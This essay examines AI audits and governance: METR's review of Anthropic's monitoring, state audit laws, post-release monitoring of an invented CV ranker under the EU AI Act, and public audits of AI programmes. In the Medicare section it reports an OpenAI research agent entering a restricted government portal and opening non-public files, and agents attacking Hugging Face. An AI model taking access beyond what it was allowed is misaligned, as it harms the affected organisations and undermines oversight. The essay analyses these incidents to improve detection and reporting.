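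Confidential material changed METR's view of Anthropic's monitoring. Examples that Anthropic had left out of its published report suggested that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. For an earlier review, of a February 2026 report, METR received a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR tries to mark the conclusions that depend on evidence the public can't see.

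"METR agrees that the risk is low" would be an accurate but misleading summary, because it omits how likely the review was to detect a high risk. Suppose a reader thinks before the review that there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and that the review never raises a false alarm. If the review would detect a high risk 95% of the time, a reassuring result lowers that chance to about 1%. If it would detect a high risk only half the time, the chance falls only to about 11%.

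METR's reason for agreeing also limits how long its conclusion can hold, because Anthropic keeps training more capable models. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's August report covered events only up to 15 July, a delay that would have seemed acceptable a year earlier but now seems long. METR published its review more than three months after 15 July.

### Whether there is a profession to do the work

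The audit requirement was contentious among some industry groups, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill*. One serious objection is that the requirement relies on a profession that doesn't exist yet. Illinois tells auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, but, as in the EU's platform audits, they have no accepted criteria to apply. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice on the lowest of their four levels. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a voluntary standard, AEF-1, for evaluators' independence and access, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that it doesn't require access to the development process, the code or the staff. If an experienced evaluator such as METR isn't confident that it would notice a high risk, a new auditor's report may provide very little assurance.

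Supporters of compulsory audits reply that demand has to come first, and Illinois gave auditors and developers about 18 months to prepare. The number of covered companies is also small. If there were eight, and each audit took ten people three months, the audits would take only 20 person-years annually. *Trust but Verify* presents a stronger evaluation system as something for California to build while its law is already in force. Gillian Hadfield, one of the researchers behind comprehension audits, has called for governments to require checks by licensed private regulators.

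The supporters' case is stronger for a handful of rich companies than for thousands of firms that sell hiring software. But demand for audits does not guarantee that they will be good. People with the right skills often come from the developers, and some may own shares in them, which Illinois rightly treats as a conflict. Brundage and colleagues would add waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Illinois has created no such body, although California is setting up a register of AI auditors. Some of these researchers work for organisations that evaluate models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from more auditing.

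Illinois could reduce the risk of poor early audits by requiring each report to state its level of assurance and by having someone else repeat part of the work, as in the Gujarat experiment.

### Auditors inside the company

An auditor who comes once a year mostly reconstructs decisions from records, while one who works inside the company could watch staff decide whether to release a model and ask why they ignored a warning. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations in the company. The evaluators would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's internal risk teams, and would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor how much of the company's research is done by AI.

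This would be much deeper access than Illinois guarantees, but it is voluntary, so Anthropic could narrow or end it. The agreement should specify who pays the evaluators, who can remove them and whether they can publish a finding that the company dislikes. Even with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams, evaluators may not see something that the company keeps from those teams.

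PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reported on 8 December that California lawmakers wanted to require the companies that build the most advanced models to have independent safety auditors stationed inside them. This was one of several proposals that week. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports two of the bills: AB 1, which would strengthen SB 53, and SB 27, which would slow the automation of AI research. All of the proposals could change before a vote.

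The bill SB 27 shows why a regulator might want an auditor on site. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that the bill would limit the share of computing that the largest developers spend on AI research, and make them wait before using a new model to automate that research. It would apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors. An outsider who only uses the public product can't tell whether a company is obeying either rule, but an embedded auditor could compare the computing records with what the research teams are doing.

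Working with a company's staff every day could also make auditors too sympathetic to the company. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants and limits how long each may stay at one plant. Auditors embedded at AI developers could rotate in the same way, though each newcomer would need time to learn systems that change every few weeks.

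## Monitoring, changes and incidents after release

A release test covers one version of a system and the kind of input it received at the time. The invented CV ranker agreed with recruiters on 92% of its test CVs, but it can become less accurate even if no one at the company changes the code. After release, the provider must keep measuring the system, decide which changes need a new assessment, and report serious harm on time.

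### Why a passed test expires

The inputs change first, which is called drift. For example, an employer that used to hire accountants starts hiring nurses, or a customer opens an office in Poland and sends CVs in a language that was rare in the test set. The right answers can drift too, as when employers stop caring about degrees but the ranker still scores candidates higher for having them.

People also adapt to the system. Applicants may ask a chatbot to rewrite their CVs using the wording of the job advertisement, so that everyone scores highly and the ranking is of little use. After a few months without a visible mistake, recruiters may stop opening the CVs at the bottom of the list.

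Suppliers update their components, and customers find new uses for the product. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, describes a retailer that buys a tool assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then feeds it attendance records and performance reviews and uses it to choose staff for promotion, although nobody tested it for that purpose.

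A system can get worse because a different system improved. In another of CERRE's examples, the provider of a hospital's software for predicting surgical risk updates it to make it more accurate for elderly patients. A second program on the ward uses those predictions to set the sensitivity of its alarms. The update changes what a "high-risk" score means, so the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the second program.

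### A monitoring plan under Article 72

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. The provider must base this monitoring on a written plan, which is part of the technical documentation.

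The 2026 amendment made the contents of the plan more flexible. The Commission was supposed to adopt a binding template by February 2026. According to the text in Osborne Clarke, it must now issue guidance that includes a template, by 2 September 2027. That is three months before the rules apply to the ranker, so the company should write its plan earlier and adjust it afterwards. It might proceed like this:

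1. **Choose what to log.** For each ranking, the ranker records its own version, the language model's version, the job type, the CV's language, the score and what the recruiter did. Without the job type, the company couldn't later tell a general decline from a problem with nurses.
2. **Get the data from customers.** Employers hold most of these records, so the contract should require them to send a monthly extract with names removed.
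3. **Obtain the right answers.** Each month, three recruiters judge 200 recent CVs, chosen at random, without seeing the ranker's recommendations.
4. **Set alert thresholds before the first results arrive,** with an action and a deadline for each.
5. **Name the person who can stop the ranker,** and a deputy for nights and holidays. Neither should depend on sales for a bonus. Employers also need a way to continue without it, such as reading CVs in order of arrival.

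The third step is the most difficult because job performance may take a year to become clear, and then only for the people employers hired. Recruiters' judgments arrive within days but share the weaknesses of the original test. Employers could also interview a small random sample of the applicants the ranker would reject, for example 2 in every 100, and slowly learn whether it was missing good candidates.

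Some limits need more than one month's data. About 80 of the 200 applicants sampled each month will be suitable, and the ranker normally misses about six of them. One extra miss raises the miss rate by more than a percentage point, so it is better to check the 10% limit on missed applicants every six months, when the samples contain about 480 suitable people.

The company can watch other signs every day, such as the spread of scores or the share of recommendations that recruiters reverse, but these are ambiguous. If reversals fall from 9% to 1%, the ranker may have improved, or recruiters may have stopped checking its recommendations.

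### One monthly check

Suppose the ranker agrees with the recruiters on 172 of the 200 CVs in March, or 86%. If its true rate were still 92%, chance alone would make monthly results vary with a standard error of:

√(0.92 × 0.08 / 200) = 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points

The result is six points below the baseline, or about three standard errors (6 / 1.9). By exact calculation, a ranker with a true rate of 92% would score 172 or lower in only about one sample in 360.

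This slightly overstates the evidence, because the 92% is an estimate from 1,000 CVs. Allowing for that, the gap is about 2.7 standard errors, which is still hard to explain by chance, so the company has strong evidence that the ranker's performance has declined. The evidence that it now fails its 90% criterion is slightly weaker, because the 95% interval around 86% runs from about 80% to 90%.

A company that checks every month will sometimes get an alarm when nothing is wrong. A lower threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more real declines:

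| Alert if the recruiters agree with | False alarm in one check | At least one false alarm in a year | Chance that one check detects a fall to 88% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 176 or fewer of 200 (two standard errors low) | 3% | 31% | 53% |
| 172 or fewer of 200 (three standard errors low) | 0.3% | 3% | 22% |

If the company tracked ten independent measures with the first threshold, it should expect about four false alarms a year, and staff would soon learn to ignore them. If it used only the second threshold, it would probably not notice for several months that a ranker had fallen to 88%.

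The company can use both. It acts at once if a result is 172 or lower. If a result is 173 to 176, it tests a second sample of 200 within a week and acts if the second result is also 176 or lower. Two results in a row of 176 or lower would happen by chance about once in a thousand times.

### What to do after an alarm

The company needs to act on the March result immediately. It first runs the original 1,000 test CVs through the live product again. If the ranker still agrees with the panel on about 920 of them, the software probably hasn't changed, and the cause is more likely to be new kinds of applicants or a new recruiter on the panel. If agreement has fallen on these CVs too, somebody has changed the software.

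Suppose the old CVs give the same result as before. The company sorts the March sample by job type and finds that 60 of the 200 CVs were for nursing jobs, and that 18 of the 28 disagreements came from them. Agreement is 70% for nursing jobs and 93% for the rest. The ranker still works for office jobs, but customers have started using it for nursing jobs too.

The person with the power to stop the ranker should switch it off for nursing vacancies that day. The company should tell the affected employers why and ask them to have a recruiter read the nursing CVs that the ranker has ranked low since customers began using it for nurses. The company could then either exclude nursing in the instructions and block it in the software, or develop and test a version for nurses. It should not just include the nurses in the average and wait until April.

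An alarm should also affect the company's public statements. Lupo and colleagues propose linking every check to the claim it supports, so that a failed check invalidates the claim. Here, the 92% in the instructions for use would be wrong for any employer hiring nurses.

### Which changes need a new assessment

The company wants to improve its ranker without repeating the conformity assessment each time. The Act requires it to repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the intended purpose.

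In a new assessment, a manufacturer needn't repeat tests on aspects that the modification doesn't affect, according to the Commission's general guide to product rules, which CERRE cites. If the company changed only the file reader, it would have to repeat the accuracy and layout tests but could probably keep its evidence on where the training data came from.

The boundary is still unclear, and the Commission's AI Office is preparing guidelines. CERRE's discussion of a hiring tool suggests how some common changes to the ranker might turn out:

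| Change | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| Retraining on the last twelve months of similar applications | Probably not, if the assessment covered it and results stay within the limits |
| An employer lowers the cut-off on the settings screen | It depends on whether the company assessed that range of settings |
| An employer extends the ranker from one type of job to all its vacancies | Unclear, because the use is still recruitment |
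| The company adds analysis of applicants' videos | Probably, because it brings new risks |
| An employer also uses it to choose staff for promotion | Probably, because this is a different listed use |

Many small updates can add up to a large change. Suppose the company lets each version score at most one point below the previous one. Five updates that each lowered agreement by 0.8 points would all pass, but together they would lower it from 92% to 88%. The company should therefore compare every version with both the previous one and the one it originally assessed.

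CERRE suggests that authorities could periodically reassess whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial change, but recommends that routine changes otherwise stay outside the rule. Its project received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow definition of substantial change. The recommendation is still reasonable, because a provider that faces a full assessment after every repair has a reason to leave faults unfixed.

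### Changes fixed in advance

Under Article 43(4), if a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the initial assessment are not substantial modifications. The definition of "substantial modification" also excludes planned changes, so planned updates to ordinary systems may not count either.

American medical-device law has a more developed version, the "predetermined change control plan", which a manufacturer can submit to the Food and Drug Administration along with its device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

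The main difference is that the American agency reviews and approves the plan before any change reaches patients, while under the EU's internal control procedure nobody outside the invented company has to read it. This could tempt a provider to write "we may improve the model from time to time" and treat every later change as foreseen.

A good plan sets requirements specific enough that a new version could fail them. The company's plan might allow retraining every three months on the same kinds of CVs and in the same languages. Each new version would have to reach 90% agreement on 1,000 fresh CVs, miss at most 10% of suitable applicants and show no significant decline for any age group. The plan would also say how to restore the previous version within an hour. It would not cover new languages, video or promotions.

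### When a supplier silently replaces the model

The ranker uses another company's language model to read CVs. Suppose the supplier replaces that model without changing its name or telling anyone. The invented company's own code stays the same, so its release control, which requires a signed test report for every new version, is not triggered.

A small test can catch this. The company sends the same 300 invented CVs through the ranker every night. On a normal night, about three recommendations differ from the usual ones because a language model's output varies between runs. On Wednesday night, 41 differ. The test doesn't show whether the new model is better or worse, but it shows within a day that something has changed, which might have taken weeks with the monthly sample.

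The company should return to the old model if the supplier still offers it, and otherwise stop the ranking until the new model has passed the release tests. It should also use the logs to find everyone the ranker scored with the untested model. If there are 1,500 such applicants, recruiters can read their CVs again before employers reject anyone.

According to CERRE, whether the replacement is a substantial modification depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated it. A plan that allowed any new model after a set of tests wouldn't cover this case, because customers received the model before anyone tested it. The answer then depends on whether the change affects compliance. A fall in agreement to 86% clearly would affect it. A rise to 94% probably would too if the ranker now missed twice as many older applicants. If every result stayed within the limits, the company could argue that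 it needs no new assessment, but it should keep the test results that support this.

The company can best prevent the problem through the written agreement that the Act requires it to have with its supplier. The agreement should give the company a fixed version of the model for its ranker, 60 days' notice of any replacement, and access to both versions during those 60 days.

### Deadlines for reporting serious incidents

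Under Article 73, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority in the country where the incident happened. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The last is the most relevant to hiring. A fall from 92% to 86% isn't a serious incident by itself, but it could be one if the ranker had started rejecting women because of their sex.

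Illinois has shorter deadlines for developers of the most capable models, starting on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)).

| Law | Event | Latest time to report |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Serious incident in general | 15 days |
| EU | Death | 10 days |
| EU | Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
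| Illinois | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| Illinois | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |

The EU periods are maximums. In general, the provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. It can send an incomplete report first. In Illinois, the 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

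The EU's 15-day reporting period starts when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If an employer notices on 1 March that the ranker has rejected every applicant over 60, but tells the company on 12 March, then on a strict reading the company has only four days left to report it, until 16 March. The contract should therefore require employers to pass on suspected incidents within a day.

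The provider must also investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. But until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Retraining the ranker too early could destroy the evidence. It is safer to stop the ranking, save an exact copy of the system with its logs, send the first report, and then start the repair.

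The European Commission has drafted guidance on what counts as a serious incident, with a reporting template. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* notes that the guidance also covers overlaps with other EU reporting duties. Companies could comment until November 2025, but no final version appears to have been published.

### The Medicare breach

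On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible, 84 days later, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

The agent opened both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Three other government systems may also have been affected (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

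Detection and notification are separate controls, and the two dates don't show how the 84 days were divided between them. If OpenAI took 80 days to notice the breach and four to report it, it would need better monitoring. If it noticed after four days and took 80 to tell anyone, better monitoring would hardly have helped, and it would need a named person with the authority and duty to contact victims.

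OpenAI also appears to have been slow to detect its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. People familiar with the investigation said the company didn't notice until well after the threat was contained and the FBI knew about it (iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*). Notification can also fail on the recipient's side. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts show delays within the Australian government too.

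An auditor can test detection and notification separately. For detection, the auditor has an agent take a forbidden but harmless action, such as opening a decoy file, and measures how long someone takes to notice. For notification, the auditor gives the duty manager a description of an invented breach on a Friday evening and measures how long the manager takes to reach the right person at the affected organisation. The second test often costs almost nothing, and might reveal that the only contact address belongs to someone who has left.

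A legal reporting duty might not have helped Australia in the Medicare breach. Illinois requires developers to report to state officials, not the victim, and Article 73 of the EU AI Act similarly requires providers to report to an authority. The critical safety incidents listed in Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* include loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, but the Medicare breach is not known to have hurt anyone. Companies therefore need their own rule for telling the people and organisations affected, with a deadline in hours or days.

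### Retirement

Switching a system off can also cause harm. Suppose the invented company retires its ranker in June 2030. One employer's calendar software uses the scores to book interviews, and another employer has trained its own model on them. The company may not know about either. It can check three months of connection logs for programs that still request scores. Then, after warning customers, it can switch the ranker off for an hour on a quiet day to find any programs it missed. Employers that move to another product should check that somebody has assessed it for the same jobs.

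Some decisions will still be open to challenge. Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, so an applicant rejected in May 2030 might ask the employer in September what part the software played. The employer has to answer, but the software company may hold the records needed to do so.

The company should save the intermediate results at the time of each ranking, including the facts that the language model extracted from the CV, along with the cut-off and the versions used. A copy of the ranker isn't enough to reconstruct a decision, because the supplier may have withdrawn the language model by the time of the review. With the saved results, a reviewer can see, for example, that the ranker missed a nursing diploma, even if nobody can run it again.

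Data protection law prevents the company from keeping everything. The technical documentation that it must keep for ten years needn't contain applicants' CVs, and the six-month minimum for logs may be too short. Under a sensible schedule, the company would keep each ranking until the period for claims has ended, keep the records in open disputes until those disputes are resolved, and delete the rest. Someone has to remain responsible for this after the development team moves to other work.

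## How AI governance programmes fail in practice

An AI governance programme is the set of policies, roles and checks an organisation uses to control its AI systems. Since late 2024, public bodies in four countries have inspected such programmes, mainly in government agencies and in hiring. They found mostly ordinary faults. Usually the organisation had a sensible rule, but nobody could show that anyone followed it.

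The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) examined the Australian Taxation Office (ATO). The GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers the American tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) uses self-reported figures from government organisations. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), audited makers of hiring tools for *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), then spoke to employers for *Recruitment rewired*. The New York State Comptroller audited both state and New York City agencies.

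| Inspection | Scope | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| ANAO, February 2025 | 43 AI models that the ATO built and uses | 74% had no completed ethics assessment |
| GAO, March 2026 | The IRS's inventory, with 126 active uses of AI | 62 entries had faults, and some tools were missing |
| New York State Comptroller, April 2025 | The state's AI policy and four agencies | No state inventory and no periodic reviews |
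| New York State Comptroller, August 2026 | Three recommendations made to New York City in 2023 | The city had only partly carried out all three |
| Netherlands Court of Audit, October 2024 | 433 systems at 70 organisations | Nobody had weighed the risks of more than half |
| ICO, November 2024 | Makers of recruitment tools | 296 recommendations |
| ICO, March 2026 | More than 30 employers, who took part voluntarily | Many probably let software make decisions alone |

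### Systems missing from the inventory

In September 2024 the ATO told its auditors that it used no AI beyond the models and tools it had already listed. A month later it told a parliamentary committee that it had also used AI to process 36 million documents, starting in 2016. In January 2025 it mentioned commercial software that contained AI. These omissions may not have been deliberate. According to ANAO, the ATO had no central inventory, so whoever answered the auditors had no complete list to consult.

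The IRS's AI inventory grew from 10 uses in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025, but GAO found that it left out ID.me, a contractor that verifies taxpayers' identities partly through biometrics, and the tools that criminal investigators use to gather information online. The IRS added a tool for detecting possible insider threats 31 months after work on it began. The officials responsible for the missing tools knew about the governance process, but not that it applied to AI supplied by contractors.

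US federal agencies have kept poor inventories of their AI uses for years. GAO found that only 5 of 20 agencies gave complete information on every use they reported for fiscal year 2022. The Small Business Administration published none of the required inventories from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*.

An inventory that relies on owners to report their own AI systems may miss some. New York City still depends on its agencies to report their own tools, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). A better method is to compile a second list from another source, such as contracts, and compare the two. Suppose an employer's inventory lists 40 AI systems, and a search of its contracts finds 20, of which 12 are in the inventory. This suggests that the inventory includes about 60% of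 the employer's systems, so the true total is probably near 40 / 0.6, or 67. The estimate will be too low if some systems, such as free chatbots that staff use without permission, tend to be missing from both lists.

The IRS could have done something similar. In 2025 it began using AI software that can search the full text of its contracts. The software was listed in the AI inventory, but nobody planned to use it to find the entries that were missing.

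### Policies with no test behind them

The Australian Taxation Office (ATO)'s data ethics framework required an assessment of each model, but in August 2024 about 32 of the 43 models in use had no completed assessment. Thirteen models took some actions automatically, including seven that selected cases for compliance action. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) also found no evidence of ongoing performance monitoring for the 14 models the ATO released between July 2023 and May 2024.

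This failure would have been easy to detect. If someone had asked for the assessments of three of the 43 models, picked at random, there would have been a 99% chance that at least one was missing. But the ATO had no effective arrangements for monitoring whether its staff followed the framework, so nobody was responsible for checking.

New York State's policy was too vague to test in this way. GovTech's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says* reports that it ran to eight pages, with two sentences on managing bias. The four audited agencies had no procedures of their own for checking that data were reliable and unbiased, and had never periodically reviewed their AI. The Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, complained that the policy left agencies "free to determine what is, or is not, responsible use of AI" (Bay News 9's *DiNapoli audit finds state agencies largely flying solo with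 AI* (2025)). The state's technology office replied that its new chief AI officer was already building a stronger framework and providing more training.

An AI policy is testable if it contains a requirement that an agency could fail to meet. "Agencies should manage bias" sets no deadline, measurement or required record. If the policy instead requires each agency to test its AI for bias every year and submit the results, the body that receives them can list the agencies that didn't.

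### Controls without an owner

The ATO set up a Data Ethics Review Panel in November 2021 to handle difficult cases, but by April 2024 the panel had never met. This doesn't show that there were no difficult cases, because staff can hardly refer ethical problems to a panel if they haven't completed the assessments that would reveal them.

Responsibility for the ATO's AI strategy was just as unclear. The committee that approved the strategy in October 2022 ceased to exist two months later. Another committee was partly meant to "fulfil" the strategy, yet the ATO told the ANAO that it had no formal role in it. This seems to have happened because the ATO spread responsibility for AI across bodies it had created for other purposes, without deciding who was accountable for each model.

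A company can also assign a control to people who don't know they're responsible for it. One maker of an AI candidate search tool didn't check whether the tool's suggestions were suitable. It relied on recruiters to report bad matches, but the ICO found that it hadn't told them it was relying on them or given them a way to report.

A committee or reporting channel that has handled no cases is a warning sign. An auditor can send it a harmless test case. In the invented CV-ranking example, someone at the company could report that the ranker gives low scores to nurses who trained abroad, and see whether anybody answers within a week. If two departments each forward the report to the other, the control has no owner.

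Owners also need authority over the people they check. New York's Department of Motor Vehicles exempted its own facial recognition system from AI oversight, although the state's technology office had determined that the system wasn't exempt. Departments shouldn't be able to exempt systems they want to keep.

### Reliance on a supplier's word

IRS officials told GAO that they hadn't known ID.me was using AI. Procurement staff explained that contracts describe the result the agency wants, not the technology that produces it. A buyer of identity checks may therefore never ask how the supplier compares faces or how often it rejects the right person.

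New York's prisons use software to monitor inmates' phone calls. The contract with the supplier contained nothing about reducing bias, although a biased tool could subject some prisoners to unnecessary investigation.

Hiring tools also raise the problem of who is responsible for applicants' data. Contracts usually started from the supplier's template and were often vague, and the ICO wrote that some appeared deliberately broad. Some suppliers claimed to be "processors", who handle data on a customer's instructions, when they themselves were deciding how to use the data. One maker of assessment games reused candidates' information to develop its products without mentioning this in its contracts.

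Buyers should be suspicious if a contract doesn't mention AI, tests or what happens to their data when the contract ends. They should also check some of the supplier's claims themselves. An employer using the hypothetical ranker could submit 200 old applications from its files and compare the ranker's recommendations with the judgments of recruiters who haven't seen those recommendations. This might show that the promised 92% agreement doesn't hold for the employer's jobs, though it wouldn't replace the supplier's tests.

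### Human review that approves everything

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who receives each job applicant's answers with a red, amber or green score. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards those rejections as solely automated decisions, for which British law requires extra safeguards. Many employers hadn't realised they were making such decisions, so they hadn't put these safeguards in place.

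Human review fails largely because of the time it takes. ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 jobs. If a recruiter spent two minutes on each, the review would take 333 hours, or about nine working weeks. The company bought the software to avoid that work, so if a rule requires somebody to review every candidate, staff will be under pressure from the first day to skip reviews.

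An employer can detect the problem in its logs by checking the time spent on each rejection and the number of reversals. Forty rejections in four minutes leave six seconds for each. Suppose the invented ranker is wrong about 5% of the people it rejects, and attentive recruiters would notice half of those mistakes. Among 400 rejections, they should reverse about ten, and the chance that they would reverse none is 0.975⁴⁰⁰, or about 1 in 25,000. An employer that finds no reversals should therefore look more closely, for instance by planting mistakes as it would before release.

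If nobody has time to review everyone, it would be more honest to treat the decision as automated and provide the safeguards. The ICO found that many employers already had procedures for contesting a decision and getting a person to intervene, so they may not need to build these from scratch.

### Assessments done after launch

Most of the hiring-tool makers had assessed their tools' effects on privacy before using them on real people. But some did so afterwards, or just before the ICO's audit, and some assessments were undated. One company had not formally tested its tool's accuracy before launch and relied on it being "at least better than random". The ICO noted that this tool gave only indicative grades, which recruiters could change, but said this standard would usually be too low for software that makes decisions by itself.

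The Dutch probation service, Reclassering Nederland, used algorithms to estimate whether offenders would commit further crimes. In February, DutchNews (2026) reported that inspectors had found the algorithms relied on old data about Swedish prisoners. In most cases they underestimated the risk of reoffending, particularly for drug users and people with serious psychological problems. The service stopped using the algorithms. Comparing predictions with the later records of a few hundred Dutch offenders might have revealed the error before the service relied on the scores.

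Late assessments are also less likely to be frank. A serious finding before launch means more work for the developers, but after launch it may mean withdrawing a product that customers depend on. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) notes that switching off an algorithm also carries risks. When the Dutch Social Insurance Bank did so, staff had to do more work by hand and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

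An auditor can catch late assessments by comparing the date of each assessment with the date the system first handled a real person's data. A better control is to have the release software block any new system that has no approved assessment. The auditor would then need to review only the exceptions.

### Findings that nobody closes

In 2023 the New York State Comptroller told New York City to adopt a unified approach to AI, find the gaps in its policies and fill them. The follow-up audit found that the city had only partly done each by April 2026. It still had not finished its requirements for approving tools or its procedures for checking data quality, accuracy and bias, according to Smart Cities Dive. Some of its risk assessments were voluntary. The city replied that it was reviewing the report, and that its latest annual list contained a record number of algorithmic tools (City & State).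 A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability was due by June 2026. By August the city had allocated six positions to it but announced little else.

Organisations rarely reject recommendations. The ATO agreed to all seven it received, the IRS agreed to all eight, and the hiring companies accepted all 296 of theirs at least in part. Because organisations accept recommendations so readily, their agreement is almost no evidence that anything will change.

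Even the word "implemented" can be unclear. ICO (2024) announced that it had followed up with the companies and confirmed that they had implemented its recommended actions. But its audit report described following up only with certain companies that had significant outstanding problems, and confirming that they had done work "towards implementing" the recommendations. One audited company said in the ICO's announcement that it was still "actively working to implement" its actions.

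A recommendation marked "in progress" in two successive reports deserves attention, especially if the evidence consists of meetings and drafts. The best remedy is to agree at the start which test will close it. Suppose auditors tell the invented company to make its ranker work better for applicants over 55. Training its data scientists shouldn't be enough to close the finding, but the company could close it by showing that the ranker agreed with recruiters on at least 90% of 500 new CVs from this group and that internal audit repeated the test.

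### Paper compliance

Some organisations have the required document but haven't done the work it describes. The document can still satisfy a customer or auditor who checks only that it exists.

The maker of assessment games had an impact assessment for each part of its tool, but it had answered several questions with "N/A" or left them unfinished, and relevant staff weren't fully aware of the controls that should have been in place. It hadn't reviewed the assessments since 2019 despite several significant changes to the tool. Another company promised in its privacy notice to keep candidates' profiles for one year, but it restarted the year whenever it updated a profile, so it kept most of its database indefinitely. The ICO's auditors looked at how the company applied the period in practice. Comparing the notice with the company's written retention policy might not have revealed the problem.

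Neither case involved a forged certificate. These inspections provide little evidence of how often forgery happens, because ANAO, GAO and the ICO examined organisations that make or use AI, not the firms that certify them. The closest evidence on the quality of audit reports is the Comptroller's review of employers' bias audits in New York City. It found potential problems, but they don't show that any auditor skipped the tests.

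Customers who suspect an empty report can ask for the raw results behind one conclusion, the names of the people who ran the test, and the identifiers of the cases in the sample. They can also compare the report with others from the same auditor. Identical descriptions of different companies' controls and long runs of perfect results are both bad signs. If ten clients each broke a rule 2% of the time and an auditor checked 25 random cases at each, the chance that all ten reports would show no deviations is 0.98²⁵⁰, or about 0.6%. There may be an innocent explanation, such as software that enforces the rule every time, but the auditor should be able to give it.

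### Why the same failures recur

A lack of skilled people explains some of what the inspectors found. One IRS research group lost 63 employees who had worked on AI at least part-time, and the agency suspended its quality reviews of the inventory after staff cuts in 2025. But 43 uses of AI that began before August 2022 had entered the internal inventory late, long before those cuts. The ATO had a data science branch that could build 43 models, so it probably had someone who could complete an ethics form.

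Unclear rules also contributed. Under American guidance, agencies were supposed to count every regression model in 2023 but not in 2024. IRS criminal investigators said they had left out commercial tools partly because the federal requirements were unclear. However, the ATO failed to follow a framework it had written, and clearer legislation wouldn't obviously have helped.

Staff time matters most for work that requires long conversations. IRS staff, for example, had to meet the people responsible for each system to understand it properly. Federal agencies told GAO that they found it hard to comply with policies while keeping up with generative AI, which they used nine times as much in 2024 as in 2023 (GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). Other remedies take very little time. GAO suggested that the IRS could require people to complete the important fields when they first submit an entry.

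Incentives probably explain more than any of these, because they account for failures that would have been easy to prevent. A team that skips an assessment launches sooner, and in most of these cases it faced no consequences. The Netherlands Court of Audit concluded that government organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk (DutchNews (2024)). British employers likewise face fewer duties if they describe a tool as only supporting a human decision.

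An organisation could separate these causes, though the inspectors didn't set out to, by announcing that from next month no system may launch without a completed assessment, and changing nothing else. If nearly every team completed one on time, the main problem was incentives. If launches stopped because the three people able to review assessments had a queue of 50, the main problem was staffing. If teams filled in the form with "N/A", the organisation would at least know that it needed to check the quality of assessments as well as count them.

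### Where the evidence is thin

Most of these findings concern governments because public auditors have to publish their results. A bank or software company that found assessments missing for 74% of its models could keep the figure private. These reports therefore don't show whether companies govern AI better than government agencies do.

Public auditors also tend to choose organisations that use a lot of AI or that somebody has complained about. The ICO's work on employers may have the opposite bias, because those employers volunteered to talk to a regulator and the ones with the most to hide probably didn't.

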